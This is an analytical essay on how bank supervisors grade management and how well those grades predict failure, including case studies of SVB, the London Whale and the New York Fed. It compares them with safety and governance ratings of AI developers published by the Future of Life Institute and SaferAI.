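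Some of the delay came from a shortage of staff. From 2002 the FDIC had aimed to cut the time it spent examining small, well-rated banks by 20%, and later by more. It entered the crisis with fewer examiners, and in some cases its own next scheduled visit to a bank was two or three years away. Ratings did not reflect the industry's condition until about the third quarter of 2009.

### Whether the management grade adds anything

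The management component should be the hardest part of the rating to reproduce from public accounts. In a working paper for the OCC, Gaul and Jones (2021) found that, from 1984 to 2020, both the composite rating and the management component alone were statistically significant predictors of later measures of bank performance and risk.

This leaves open whether the management grade helps someone who already knows the financial ratios. A bank with many bad loans is likely to get a poor management grade too, so the grade could predict trouble without adding any information beyond the loan figures.

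Two other studies address the overlap. Arif, Bushman and colleagues (2022), in *Human judgments of executive teams' human capital*, found that among banks that started in similar overall health, those whose executives received better assessments later had fewer bad loans and were less likely to fail. Dahl and Coster (2022), in *Subjective Assessment of Managerial Performance and Decisionmaking in Banking*, isolated the part of the management rating that was statistically independent of the more quantitative components. Between 2011 and 2017, banks that did better on this part were later more likely to have other components upgraded and less likely to have them downgraded.

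The second test is partly circular, because examiners also set the later ratings, and the earlier management grade could influence their judgment. Dahl and Coster also looked at how a holding company divides resources among the banks it owns, which examiners do not decide. Subsidiaries with better subjective assessments tended to receive more. However, the parent company may be responding to the grade itself, since a poor grade brings restrictions.

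The management grade may also be most useful when it differs from the rest of the rating. *Grading bank managers* found that banks tended to perform better later if their management grade was better than their composite rating, and worse if it was worse. This relationship was stronger when the economy was uncertain.

So the management grade probably adds information that the accounts don't contain. The best evidence is the result on bad loans, because examiners' opinions of the managers don't affect whether borrowers repay. It is less clear how much the grade adds, and critics argue that it is too subjective to be relied on heavily.

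### What supervisors did about the banks they rated badly

*Supervising Failing Banks* shows that supervisors usually acted on forecasts of failure, at least shortly before a bank failed. Examinations in the last year before failure lasted 51 days on average, compared with 31 for all banks. Federal agencies, which are usually stricter than state ones, led 87% of these examinations, compared with 60% normally.

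Examinations also led banks to revise their accounts. Banks often revise figures they have already filed, but the chance of a revision to income or equity jumped in the month of an examination and just after it. Among banks examined by federal and state agencies on a fixed rotation, federal examinations had a larger effect, so examiners caused at least some of the revisions. In the quarter after an examination, a bank within a year of failure had a 30% chance of revising its equity down and a 2% chance of revising it up. Revisions after examinations could account for up to half of the fall in failing banks' capital ratios over their last five years.

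More than 80% of the banks that failed had been under a public enforcement action, compared with 35% of the banks that survived. Only about a quarter had been under the most drastic kind, prompt corrective action, which has strict formal requirements. Supervisors closed most of the failed banks, nearly always on a Friday, and arranged for another bank to take over the deposits. Depositors very rarely forced a closure by withdrawing their money. The deposit insurance fund lost an average of 23 cents for each dollar of the failed banks' assets.

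Correia and colleagues used the rotation between state and federal examiners to find out what strictness achieved. Some banks happened to be due for a federal examination early in the financial crisis. Supervisors soon became so busy that they could look closely only at banks they had already identified as troubled, so a strict first examination led to strict treatment for the rest of the crisis.

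Banks that drew the stricter examiner recognised more losses and paid much less in dividends. They were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail during the crisis, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4% in the sample. Supervisors closed the ones that failed about a year sooner, and each failure cost the insurance fund less, by an amount equal to about 9% of the bank's assets. The stricter treatment also hurt borrowers, since these banks lent less in every category, including business loans with low default rates. The experiment covers state-chartered banks with less than $10 billion in assets, so the results may not apply to very large banks.

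### When the forecast changes the outcome

It is hard to judge CAMELS ratings by counting failures, because the ratings can affect which banks fail. A bad rating leads supervisors to demand that the bank raise capital, stop paying dividends or replace its managers. If the bank recovers as a result, the rating looks like a false alarm in the statistics.

Suppose examiners give a 5 to 100 banks, 40 of which would fail without intervention. If supervisors save half of those 40, the record will show 20 failures and 80 false alarms. If they do nothing, it will show 40 failures and 60 false alarms. The same ratings would look more accurate when supervisors did nothing, even though twice as many banks failed.

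Supervision may have prevented some bank failures after 2008. Nearly 1,800 banks were problem banks at some point between the start of 2008 and March 2017, and 523 banks failed. Even if every bank that failed had first been classified as a problem bank, about 70% of problem banks did not fail. The FDIC reports that a number of banks corrected their problems after only an informal enforcement action. Nobody knows how many of the other survivors would have failed without supervisors' demands, and how many were never in much danger.

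Some evidence suggests that banks respond to the rating itself. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that when a rating was one grade harsher than their model predicted, the company's assets later fell by 5.9% and its capital ratios rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points. Unexpectedly lenient ratings were associated with a small rise in bad loans, about 0.1 percentage points on an average of 1.3%. These estimates could overstate the rating's effect, because examiners may have been harsh based on private information about banks that were about to shrink anyway. But the estimates were similar after adjusting for some examiners being consistently tougher than others, and several checks on how supervisors assigned examiners to banks did not overturn them.

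Closures, by contrast, make ratings look better at predicting failure than they are. The authorities that give a bank a 5 often also decide when it closes, so a rating can predict failure partly by predicting what supervisors will do. In the rotation study, similar banks failed more often when a stricter examiner happened to arrive first. Strict examiners give worse ratings and close more banks, so ratings and failures would be correlated to some extent even if no examiner had any special insight. This inflates the one-year figures most, because the rating and the decision to close are closest together in time. It has less effect on forecasts several years ahead, where ratings did badly.

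Examinations also affect the benchmark because they help shape the accounts a model uses. Correia and colleagues tested how much this matters by leaving out later revisions to the accounts. The one-year AUC of a model based on income and funding fell only from 0.933 to 0.929. This drop probably understates the examiners' contribution. Banks may file honest figures because they expect an examination, and losses that examiners find can appear in the next set of accounts without any revision to earlier ones.

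*Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) provides a rougher, historical comparison. It went back to 1863 and found that simple accounting measures made failures highly predictable throughout, as losses mounted, solvency declined and banks relied more and more on expensive funding. The AUC for individual failures was around 0.86 before federal deposit insurance and 0.95 in the modern period. Better-checked accounts may explain part of the improvement, but depositors' runs also closed banks in the earlier period, and the timing of a run is hard to predict from a balance sheet. The older figure suggests that accounts would still give useful warnings with much less supervision. But a model's accuracy depends partly on examiners' visits, so this finding does not support replacing examiners with a model.

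## What ratings of management and governance measure and miss

The management grade in CAMELS probably adds information that a bank's accounts lack. It is also the part of the rating that banks complain about most, and US agencies are rewriting it. Organisations with no inside access also grade how companies are run. Commercial firms have sold governance ratings of listed companies to investors since the early 2000s, and safety groups now grade AI developers.

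### What examiners judge

The text that examiners have used since 1996 lists twelve factors for grading management. The proposal that the FFIEC published in the Federal Register in May 2026 would keep eight of them, some in new words:

- how well the board and executives oversee the bank;
- how well they plan for new products and changing conditions;
- whether controls over the bank's main activities work;
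- whether managers get accurate and timely information about risk;
- whether audits, internal controls and records are adequate;
- whether the bank obeys the law;
- whether one person dominates the board or management;
- whether the bank avoids excessive pay, self-dealing and conflicts of interest.

It would drop the depth of the management team and its succession plans, the bank's response to recommendations from auditors and supervisors, and its willingness to serve the community's banking needs. It would also drop the bank's overall performance and risk profile, because other parts of the rating cover them.

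Examiners can check some of these factors against records, such as whether an audit took place or whether a risk report reached the board on time. They have to use judgement to decide whether the directors understood the report. A bank's response to criticism is one of the easier factors to check, because supervisors record when they issue and close each finding. Dropping this factor would also give banks less reason to resolve findings, since a poor management grade is one of the penalties for leaving them open. This would lower *c* in the inequality from the first section, although supervisors could still escalate to a formal order.

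Under the proposal, weak risk management would normally justify a poor grade (3 or worse) only if it results in "material financial risk" to the bank. Examiners could also give a 3 to a bank that has unreliable financial reports, fails to safeguard its assets or significantly breaks the law. They could consider factors outside the list only in exceptional circumstances or if business practices changed, and they would have to write down their reasons.

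The FFIEC has since settled on a final version, which each agency still has to adopt.

### The complaint that the grade is subjective

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, argues that the management grade is subjective and has too much weight in the composite rating. It says examiners use the grade to make banks obey, so a bank that resists their demands can get a poor grade however strong its finances are. The institute also thinks the grade is redundant because examiners already take management into account when they grade the other five components. It wants the agencies to abolish the component or replace it with a narrower one on operational risks and internal controls.

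In the agencies' own analysis of ratings from 2000 to 2025, the management component had the most influence on the composite rating, especially in recent years. This partly supports the point about weight, but it does not show that the weight was excessive. When nearly all banks have enough capital and few bad loans, their financial grades hardly differ, so most of the differences between composite ratings have to come from management.

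There is better evidence that ratings are subjective, since federal examiners were much harsher than state examiners on the same banks. Research that the agencies cite links downgrades to slower growth in lending, so mistaken downgrades can also hurt borrowers. A bank with a poor management grade can lose its legal status as "well managed", and with it the ability to expand in some ways without prior approval. That would remain true even if the grade lost its special weight in the composite rating.

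A careless lender can look excellent in a boom, as many construction lenders did in 2006, so defenders of the management grade can argue that examiners are able to spot trouble before it shows in the accounts. Research on past ratings only partly supports this. Gaul and Jones, among others, found that the grade helps predict later trouble. But before the 2008 crisis, examiners often noticed weak practices without reflecting them in the rating.

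The agencies accept that their changes could make ratings less informative, though they think this unlikely. They cite Correia and colleagues' finding that ratings have been more informative about failure than balance sheets alone. As the previous section showed, that holds only for failures within a year.

The effect of the proposed text will depend largely on how examiners interpret "material financial risk". A risk can be material before it causes any loss, so the text allows early warnings. But if examiners wait until a bank's figures get worse, the management grade will mostly repeat the other five. The FFIEC also asked in May whether a poor management grade should be rare at a bank whose other grades are all satisfactory. The results of *Grading bank managers* suggest that the grade may be most useful in those cases.

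### Well managed, with deficient governance

The Federal Reserve has already reduced the consequences of a poor governance grade at the largest banks. The law firm Orrick lists three components in the Fed's rating system for these banks' holding companies: capital, liquidity, and governance and controls. On each component, a firm can broadly meet expectations, conditionally meet them, or fail with a grade of "deficient-1" or the worse "deficient-2". Until recently, a single deficient-1 prevented a firm from counting as well managed, which restricted its acquisitions and some of its activities.

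The Federal Reserve's *Revisions to the Large Financial Institution Rating System* (2025) changed that test. Bloomberg Government's *Fed Makes It Easier for Banks to Get 'Well Managed' Rating* (2025) explains that a firm can now have one deficient-1 rating and still count as well managed. It still loses that status if it has a second deficient-1 or any deficient-2. The new test took effect on 16 January 2026 and applies to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises regulation.

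A bank can therefore have deficient governance and controls and still officially count as well managed. The Board said it made the change because the old test denied that label to firms with enough financial and operational strength to operate safely. The vote was six to one (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). Governor Michael Barr dissented, writing that the new definition would weaken the oversight of large banks and make the banking system more vulnerable (Federal Reserve, 2025).

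According to *Fed's new LFI regime most lenient since 2020*, the revision was set to reduce the share of large banks classified as not well managed to its lowest level since at least 2020. That drop would come from the new definition, so it would not be evidence that the banks are better run.

### Commercial ratings of corporate governance

After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, investors began to pay for ratings of how well American companies were governed. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest seller, said its ratings could have helped some investors avoid the huge losses of the Enron period. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) tested such claims for four ratings, using companies' grades at the end of 2005.

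| Seller | How it produced the rating | US companies rated |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | Formula with about 64 governance variables, weighted by their past correlation with risk and performance | 5,059 |
| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | Formula based on hundreds of yes-or-no questions | 1,565 |
| The Corporate Library | Analysts' judgement, expressed as a grade from A to F | 1,906 |
| Audit Integrity | Formula based mainly on patterns in the accounts | 6,714 |

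The four firms' ratings were mostly unrelated, so either the firms were measuring different things or their ratings contained a lot of error. ISS and GMI agreed to some extent, with a correlation of 0.48, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The other five pairs had correlations between about −0.01 and 0.08.

Some of the error may have come from changes to the rating formulas. Companies rarely alter their takeover defences, and The Corporate Library's grades for these defences hardly changed from one year to the next, with a correlation of 0.94. The equivalent ISS grades had a year-to-year correlation of only 0.25, and Daines and colleagues suggest that ISS may have changed how it calculated them.

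The ratings were also poor at predicting trouble. About 6% of the companies restated their earnings, correcting figures they had already published. Companies with better GMI and Audit Integrity ratings restated less often, but the overall ISS and Corporate Library ratings had no significant relationship with restatements.

GMI's rating seemed to predict restatements best, but even its contribution was small. Of the 1,489 companies in that test, 108 restated. A statistical model that used only ordinary financial information, such as debt and size, flagged 98 companies, of which 11 restated. With the GMI rating added, the model flagged 240, of which 28 restated, so it caught 17 more restatements but raised 125 more false alarms. In both versions, roughly one in nine flagged companies restated, compared with one in fourteen of all the companies. A fairer test would have had both versions flag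 the same number of companies.

Shareholders brought class-action lawsuits against 191 companies over the following two years. Audit Integrity's rating predicted these lawsuits best. Adding it to a model raised the number of sued companies the model correctly identified from 34 to 43, but also added 28 false alarms. That improvement probably overstates how much the rating would help an investor, because Daines and colleagues tested the model on the same companies they had used to build it.

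Companies with better Audit Integrity ratings also later had somewhat better profits and share returns. The same was true, to a lesser extent, of companies with better ratings from The Corporate Library. The ISS rating, perhaps the best known of the four, predicted almost nothing. Audit Integrity's rating was the least like a governance rating, since it was based mainly on financial statements.

Other research is also mixed. Daines and colleagues cite work by Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, who found mixed evidence that several of The Corporate Library's ratings predicted profits and share prices. Their method allowed for performance affecting governance as well as the reverse. An academic index made up mostly of takeover defences at first seemed to predict higher returns, but later work by Core, Guay and Rusticus cast doubt on this. Several studies that favoured the commercial ratings had compared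 them with past or current results, which is an easy test for a rating like ISS's because ISS set its weights by looking at past performance.

Bank examiners' management grades seem to have predicted outcomes better than commercial governance ratings. One likely reason is that examiners read board papers and question staff, while commercial raters relied mainly on public filings and company surveys. The Corporate Library's analysts also used judgement, but their ratings were not clearly better than those produced by formulas, so judgement may add little without inside information. But the studies measured different outcomes at different kinds of company, so they can't show that access to inside information explains the difference.

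### Grades for AI developers

Raters of AI developers also work mostly from public documents. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff collected company documents, research papers, test results and news reports up to 3 June and sent each company a 35-question survey. They sorted this evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A to F in the domains they knew, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. Each company's overall score is an average of its domain averages.

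SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, uses a more mechanical method. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies, which are documents explaining how a developer will identify and control the most severe risks from its models. The SaferAI researchers checked each framework against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, gave each criterion a fixed weight, and published the reasons for all 780 scores. The totals ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

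Both organisations rated these five companies:

| Company | Future of Life Institute, overall score (maximum 4.3) | Future of Life Institute, governance grade | SaferAI, framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 16% |

The two ratings rank the companies in almost the same order, so they agree much more closely than the commercial governance ratings did. But five companies is a very small sample, and the ratings are not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence in one of its six domains. A third rater, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to scope, since they score only the framework while others also count research and documents about particular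 models. Their scores are also older and do not reflect Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its framework.

Three of the institute's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether a company publishes its policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. The fourth is whether its legal structure puts safety ahead of profit. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. At OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba, reviewers found that the company's record did not match its policy. Meta's policy got reasonable marks, for example, but the company was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which a rater who read only the policy would have missed.

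A company with a low grade could fairly object that it does more internally than it publishes. The institute accepts that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. For example, xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the first edition for which it did not answer the survey. Its safety work may have got worse, or the reviewers may have had less information. The institute also accepts that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

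A company could also object to some of the indicators. Companies earn credit on one for answering the institute's own survey, and on another for endorsing a 2025 statement that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. The second measures a company's opinion on policy more than the safety of its work.

SaferAI discloses a possible conflict of interest, having helped G42, which came third with 24%, write its framework. SaferAI publishes the reasons for its scores, so anyone can check whether G42's was too generous.

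### Too few companies and too few disasters

Nobody can yet say whether these grades predict anything. Researchers could test bank ratings against hundreds of failures, but the Future of Life Institute grades only nine companies. If one of the nine had a disaster, there would be a one in nine chance that it was the company with the lowest grade, even if the grades were worthless. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. If two companies had disasters, the chance that they were the two with the lowest grades would be one in 36, so a match would be fairly good evidence that the grades predict disasters.

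The companies with the highest grades might also be at greater risk. Anthropic and OpenAI lead the Index but also build some of the most capable models, so they could have a disaster first despite taking more precautions. This resembles the selection problem with closely supervised banks. The grades measure what a company does about risk, but not how much risk remains given the danger of what it builds.

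Some newer ratings test the models themselves. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests of four models' safeguards. The testers broke the safeguards on the xAI and Google models for under $300 each but did not break those on the Anthropic and OpenAI models. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) reports large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents. These tests measure products, not governance, but researchers could eventually check governance grades against their results.

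### What a grader can and cannot see

Stated policies are the easiest thing to grade because anyone can read the document and check whether it contains a commitment. Stelling and colleagues say explicitly that their scores measure only this. A company can get full marks for a danger threshold that is far too high, or for promising an audit by people who don't know enough to do it.

Staffing is also fairly easy to grade if a company discloses it, because someone either holds a post or doesn't. Among the twelve frameworks, only Anthropic's described a post similar to a chief risk officer, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These facts are useful, but they don't show whether the person in the post can stop a profitable project. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI because its leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group.

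How quickly a firm fixes problems is probably the best measurable item, because it reflects what the firm did rather than what it promised. Measuring it requires an outsider who records each problem and later checks the repair. Bank examiners do this routinely, but an outsider with only public documents cannot. The figures can also be misread, since a firm can close many trivial findings quickly and leave a serious one open.

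Candour is much harder to grade, because a rater who relies on a company's own reports has to assume that they are honest. Bank examiners can partly get round this by comparing what different people tell them. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, for a similar reason, its focus on documents may lead it to undervalue safety culture.

How a company will behave under competitive pressure is also hard to predict, because a promise is easy to keep until a rival is about to overtake. According to the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approach certain dangers. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A rater who gave credit for the original pledges would have mispredicted the companies' behaviour, even after reading the documents correctly.

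Unknown hazards are a different problem because nobody can list them for a grader to check. A grader can instead ask whether a company has a process for finding new kinds of danger, and none of the twelve frameworks scored above 10% on this criterion. A high score would show that the company was looking, but not that it had found what mattered. Looking in the right place may not be enough either, as the FDIC's reassuring 2003 review of construction lending around Atlanta shows.

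### How firms respond to being graded

Ratings can change firms as well as describe them. The agencies' proposal to revise CAMELS cites work by Bergin and Stiroh, who found that a rating informs the bank, triggers legal restrictions and gives the bank an incentive to behave differently. A bank that wants a better rating can reduce its risks, or it can work on whatever examiners look at, which is often cheaper.

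Companies could hire ISS to help them raise the governance scores it gave them, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010), and they got extra credit if their directors took ISS courses. Taking a course is easy and may do little to prevent fraud. RiskMetrics, which had bought ISS, announced in February 2010 that it was dropping the single score, and its replacement gave no credit for the courses. Gujarat's factory auditors had a conflict of interest similar to ISS's.

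A developer could raise its SaferAI score in a similar way. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best provision any competitor has on each criterion would score 51%, almost three times the median. Keeping the new promises would make the company safer, but it could get the same score just by copying the text. The researchers recognise that public ratings may encourage promises made mainly for reputation. They also report that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results but then released its Grok 4 model without the document that would normally contain them.

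SaferAI gives more points for "we will" than for "we may consider", but the law can discourage firm commitments. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, so a company that writes "we will" has more to lose if it fails to deliver. A careful lawyer might therefore advise vague wording, which would lower the score and make the framework less useful to outsiders even if the company's practices stayed the same.

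US bank supervisors face a related trade-off. In their May proposal, they acknowledge that managers may neglect risk management practices that do not affect the grade. FFIEC chair Michelle Bowman, in a statement published by the credit union regulator NCUA, presents the revision as a move towards transparency and predictability. A bank that knows exactly what examiners will grade can prepare for it, but it also knows what it can ignore without lowering its grade. Keeping the criteria secret would make ratings harder to game, but banks would not know what to improve, and outsiders could not check whether the grades were fair.

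A grader can avoid some of this trade-off by publishing the criteria but not which items it will check. In Gujarat, the auditors knew the pollution limits but not which fifth of their readings someone would repeat. A bank examiner can do the same by choosing loan files at random. The grader needs inside access to do this, so it is not an option for someone who rates AI developers from their published documents.

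## Bank failures and losses under close supervision

Examiners at the largest US banks have the inside access that raters of AI developers lack, yet some of these banks have failed or lost billions of dollars under their supervision. The official reviews of these cases are the best public record of what supervisors knew and how they responded.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when venture capital was plentiful and its customers had a lot of cash to deposit. According to Tarullo, 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, compared with about 45% across the industry. SVB had put much of this money into long-term government-backed bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The rules let a bank of its size leave such losses out of its regulatory capital, so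 its capital ratios looked healthy. It reported equity of $15 billion, but its equity was about minus $3 billion with the bonds valued at market prices.

On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the authorities closed the bank on 10 March.

The Federal Reserve, SVB's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own work and published the results within weeks, along with many confidential documents. The dates below come mainly from that review.

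| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2017 to 2020 | Examiners rate SVB 2 overall, 2 for management and 1 for liquidity every year. The hours they spend on scheduled work there fall by more than 40%. |
| February 2021 | SVB's parent company passes $100 billion in assets and moves into the Fed's programme for large banks. |
| March to July 2021 | The San Francisco Fed sets up a new team of 20 to replace one of about eight. The old team finishes its last ratings, which are still 2, 2 and 1. |
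| November 2021 | The new team issues six findings on liquidity. It considers a failing grade for governance but decides to wait. |
| May 2022 | Three findings demand immediate action on the board, risk management and internal audit. |
| July 2022 | SVB fails its own test of whether it could meet withdrawals under stress. Supervisors take no action. |
| August 2022 | The management and overall grades fall from 2 to 3, and liquidity from 1 to 2. Staff plan a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement. |
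| November 2022 | Examiners issue their first finding on interest rate risk and plan to lower that grade too. |
| December 2022 | The team warns senior Fed staff that SVB could face heavy losses if it had to sell bonds to pay depositors. |
| February 2023 | Staff name SVB to the Fed's Board as a bank with significant risks. |
| 10 March 2023 | SVB closes with 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The memorandum is still a draft. |

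SVB had an overall rating of 2 until August 2022 and, according to the Fed's records, a 3 for its last seven months, though it is sometimes said to have failed with a 2.

### What examiners saw and what they required

Examiners noticed weaknesses related to interest rates in three annual examinations in a row, starting with the one for 2020. Until the finding of November 2022, they raised these only in written advice or spoken remarks, which did not oblige the bank to act. SVB had been breaking its own limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumptions about how long depositors would stay, which left the risk unchanged. It also removed hedges that would have protected it against rising rates. Tarullo finds it hard to imagine a clearer warning to a supervisor than a bank that changes its model when it dislikes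 the result.

The examiners issued formal findings about SVB's liquidity but still graded it as satisfactory. When SVB failed its own stress test, both the bank and its supervisors described the shortfall as "operational". The Federal Reserve later concluded that SVB had violated a liquidity regulation and that examiners should have demanded immediate action.

Of SVB's grades, management most clearly lagged behind what examiners had written. They had repeatedly described weak risk management, but the grade stayed at 2 through 2021, and the reviewers found no sign that anyone had discussed lowering it. In 2021 staff also told SVB to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but they later dropped the memorandum because they thought policymakers would not pursue it.

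Supervisors also failed to recognize that so many large depositors in one industry might leave together. A standard Fed measure made SVB's funding look stable because it counted most of these deposits as "core". According to Tarullo, the Fed's inspector general found that supervisors were reassured by the safety of government bonds and overlooked that higher interest rates would lower their price. A model that Fed staff ran in Washington had pointed to a possible liquidity problem at SVB, but the public record shows no follow-up.

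The examiners had spread their attention thinly. Of SVB's 31 open findings, only seven were directly about liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that brought the bank down, and about thirteen were about information technology and data security. The technology and security weaknesses may well have been real, but SVB's managers had a long list of findings to work through, and the most important ones did not stand out.

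The *p* in the first section's inequality was therefore too low for the combination of risks that led to failure. For liquidity and management, the larger problem was *q*, because examiners had found serious weaknesses but were slow to act on them.

### Why action took so long

Staff told the Fed's reviewers that they had felt pressure for several years to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising them. No written policy required this. The Federal Reserve also described a culture of consensus, in which Reserve Banks had the authority to set ratings but in practice sought agreement from the Board's staff in Washington. The Board's staff also graded the Reserve Banks' supervision, and rated San Francisco's large-bank programme "strong" for 2022, the year before SVB failed.

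In autumn 2021 the new team already thought that SVB's governance might deserve a failing grade, but the old rating slowed them down. Colleagues had rated the bank satisfactory a few months earlier, and supervisors decided they did not yet have enough support for a downgrade. The memorandum then took more than seven months to draft, partly because staff were considering whether to wait for the results of further examinations.

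Later reviewers have divided the blame differently. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the inspector general found too few examiners assigned to SVB and a badly handled change of team. The GAO recommended in 2024 that the Fed escalate problems faster. *How US Bank Regulation Failed SVB and Its Supervisors* (Feldberg, Mott and Cetina, 2025), which Tarullo cites on the dispute over whether the rules were too weak, blames regulation in its title. The Fed's review lends that view some support. Under the liquidity rules that applied before 2019, SVB would have been about 9% short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022, and would have had to fix the shortfall whatever its examiners thought. Rosengren and Comati also ask whether better supervision and regulation could have prevented the failure, but they examine the risks SVB built up over the 15 years after it passed $10 billion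 in assets, according to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy's summary of their work.

The reviews have also become political. Michael Barr, who led the Fed's review in 2023, put some of the blame on the lighter approach taken before he became head of supervision. His successor, Michelle Bowman, wanted an outside review instead. She announced its first results in September (Bowman, 2026, *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*) and said they supported her call for new reporting practices among Fed supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*). Both officials had a policy to defend, so the dated documents are better evidence of the cause than either official's account. A former senior supervisor told Tarullo that "everything" had gone wrong at SVB.

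### What a post-mortem leaves out

Inspectors general must investigate when a bank failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, but nobody investigates the failures that supervisors prevent. If examiners persuade a bank to sell its long-term bonds in time, the bank doesn't fail and the correspondence stays confidential. We therefore can't use case reports to estimate how often close supervision fails. If examiners had supervised ten banks like SVB and got nine of them to fix their problems, the public record would look much the same as it does now.

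Tarullo also cautions that reviewers know the outcome, so a decision that was reasonable at the time may look foolish to them. He adds that they choose what to include and may want to protect or blame particular people. The reports on the 2023 failures contain very little about discussions among supervisors, so readers often cannot tell whether an examiner raised the right concern and was overruled.

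He still thinks the cases are some evidence. Three of the country's 30 largest banks failed within two months. The FDIC's review of Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend as SVB, also described supervisors who acted slowly, had trouble filling posts and lacked the right skills. First Republic, the third, is weaker evidence, because it might have survived if the other two had not started a panic. Many of the criticisms repeat what the Fed had written about its own work after the 2008 crisis. That makes it hard to treat SVB as a freak event, although we can't calculate a failure rate from it.

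### The London Whale

SVB's supervisors had only recently increased their attention to the bank. JPMorgan Chase had far more examiners on site in 2012, about 65 from the OCC and about 40 from the New York Fed. That year its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers default. One of the office's traders in London held positions so large that rivals called him the London Whale.

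*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, a 2013 report by a Senate subcommittee, describes what the bank had not told these examiners. The bank left the portfolio out of routine reports to the OCC, did not mention that the portfolio had tripled in size in early 2012, and answered questions with general assurances. But the OCC also missed signs that it could see. It received reports that the office was breaking its risk limits and did not investigate. It also did not notice when some monthly reports stopped arriving, or question a new risk model that sharply lowered the measured risk of the trades.

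The Fed's inspector general found in 2014 that the New York Fed had recognised risks in the same office years earlier. The New York Fed had planned two examinations there, and a Fed team comparing several banks had recommended a third, but none took place. The New York Fed also did not discuss its concerns with the OCC. The inspector general could not say whether an examination would have uncovered the weaknesses behind the loss.

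JPMorgan earned a record profit that year, so the loss never endangered the bank. But the case shows that *p* can be low for a particular desk even with a hundred people on site, if none of them is looking at it. An examiner depends on the bank for most information, and a bank that wants to hide a position can leave it out of the report. Noticing that a report is missing takes no special access, but somebody has to be responsible for checking.

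### Capture at the New York Fed

Capture is a common explanation for this kind of passivity. After the 2008 crisis, the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to examine what had gone wrong in its supervision. His 2009 report described excessive deference to banks and a culture in which staff feared speaking up and sought consensus. Tarullo notes that the New York Fed neither formally adopted the draft nor published it at the time. It became public through the commission that Congress set up to investigate the crisis.

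Carmen Segarra's recordings illustrated the same complaint. Segarra, a lawyer, joined the New York Fed in 2011 and worked as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no proper firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed dismissed her after seven months, and she said it was because she had refused to change her conclusion. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published parts of them in 2014. In some of the recordings, supervisors who had doubts about a Goldman transaction discuss how gently to raise them with the bank.

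The New York Fed denied Segarra's allegations, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman's policy. The recordings concern only one team at one bank, but they are unusual evidence because they show supervisors talking before anyone knew how the matter would end, which no inspector general's report does. Supervisors' deference seems to have continued after the Beim report, which was two years old when Segarra arrived.

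In 2019 the GAO examined the OCC's supervision of large banks and concluded that the agency could do more to address the risk of capture. The GAO's concerns included how well examiners documented their decisions. If a file contains only the final version of a conclusion, reviewers can't tell from it whether the conclusion was softened.

Tarullo is sceptical that capture explains most of the problem. An examiner might go easy on a bank in the hope of a job there, but a bank has good reason to hire the most rigorous examiner it can find. He cites Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, who concluded that banks hire supervisors mainly for their expertise, particularly when enforcement becomes stricter. This agrees with Agarwal and colleagues' findings on lenient state examiners.

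Tarullo finds a more likely explanation in examiners' career incentives within the agency. Senior officials can't watch every examiner, so they set priorities, which gradually become a checklist. Examiners who cover the whole list are safe, but those who skip an item to pursue an unfamiliar risk may be reprimanded. They may also be overruled, which is worse if the bank finds out, because it can then ignore their later requests. Tarullo has asked many supervisors whether they worry about being blamed if their bank fails. They generally replied that a failure is unlikely and far off, while displeasing their superiors has immediate consequences.

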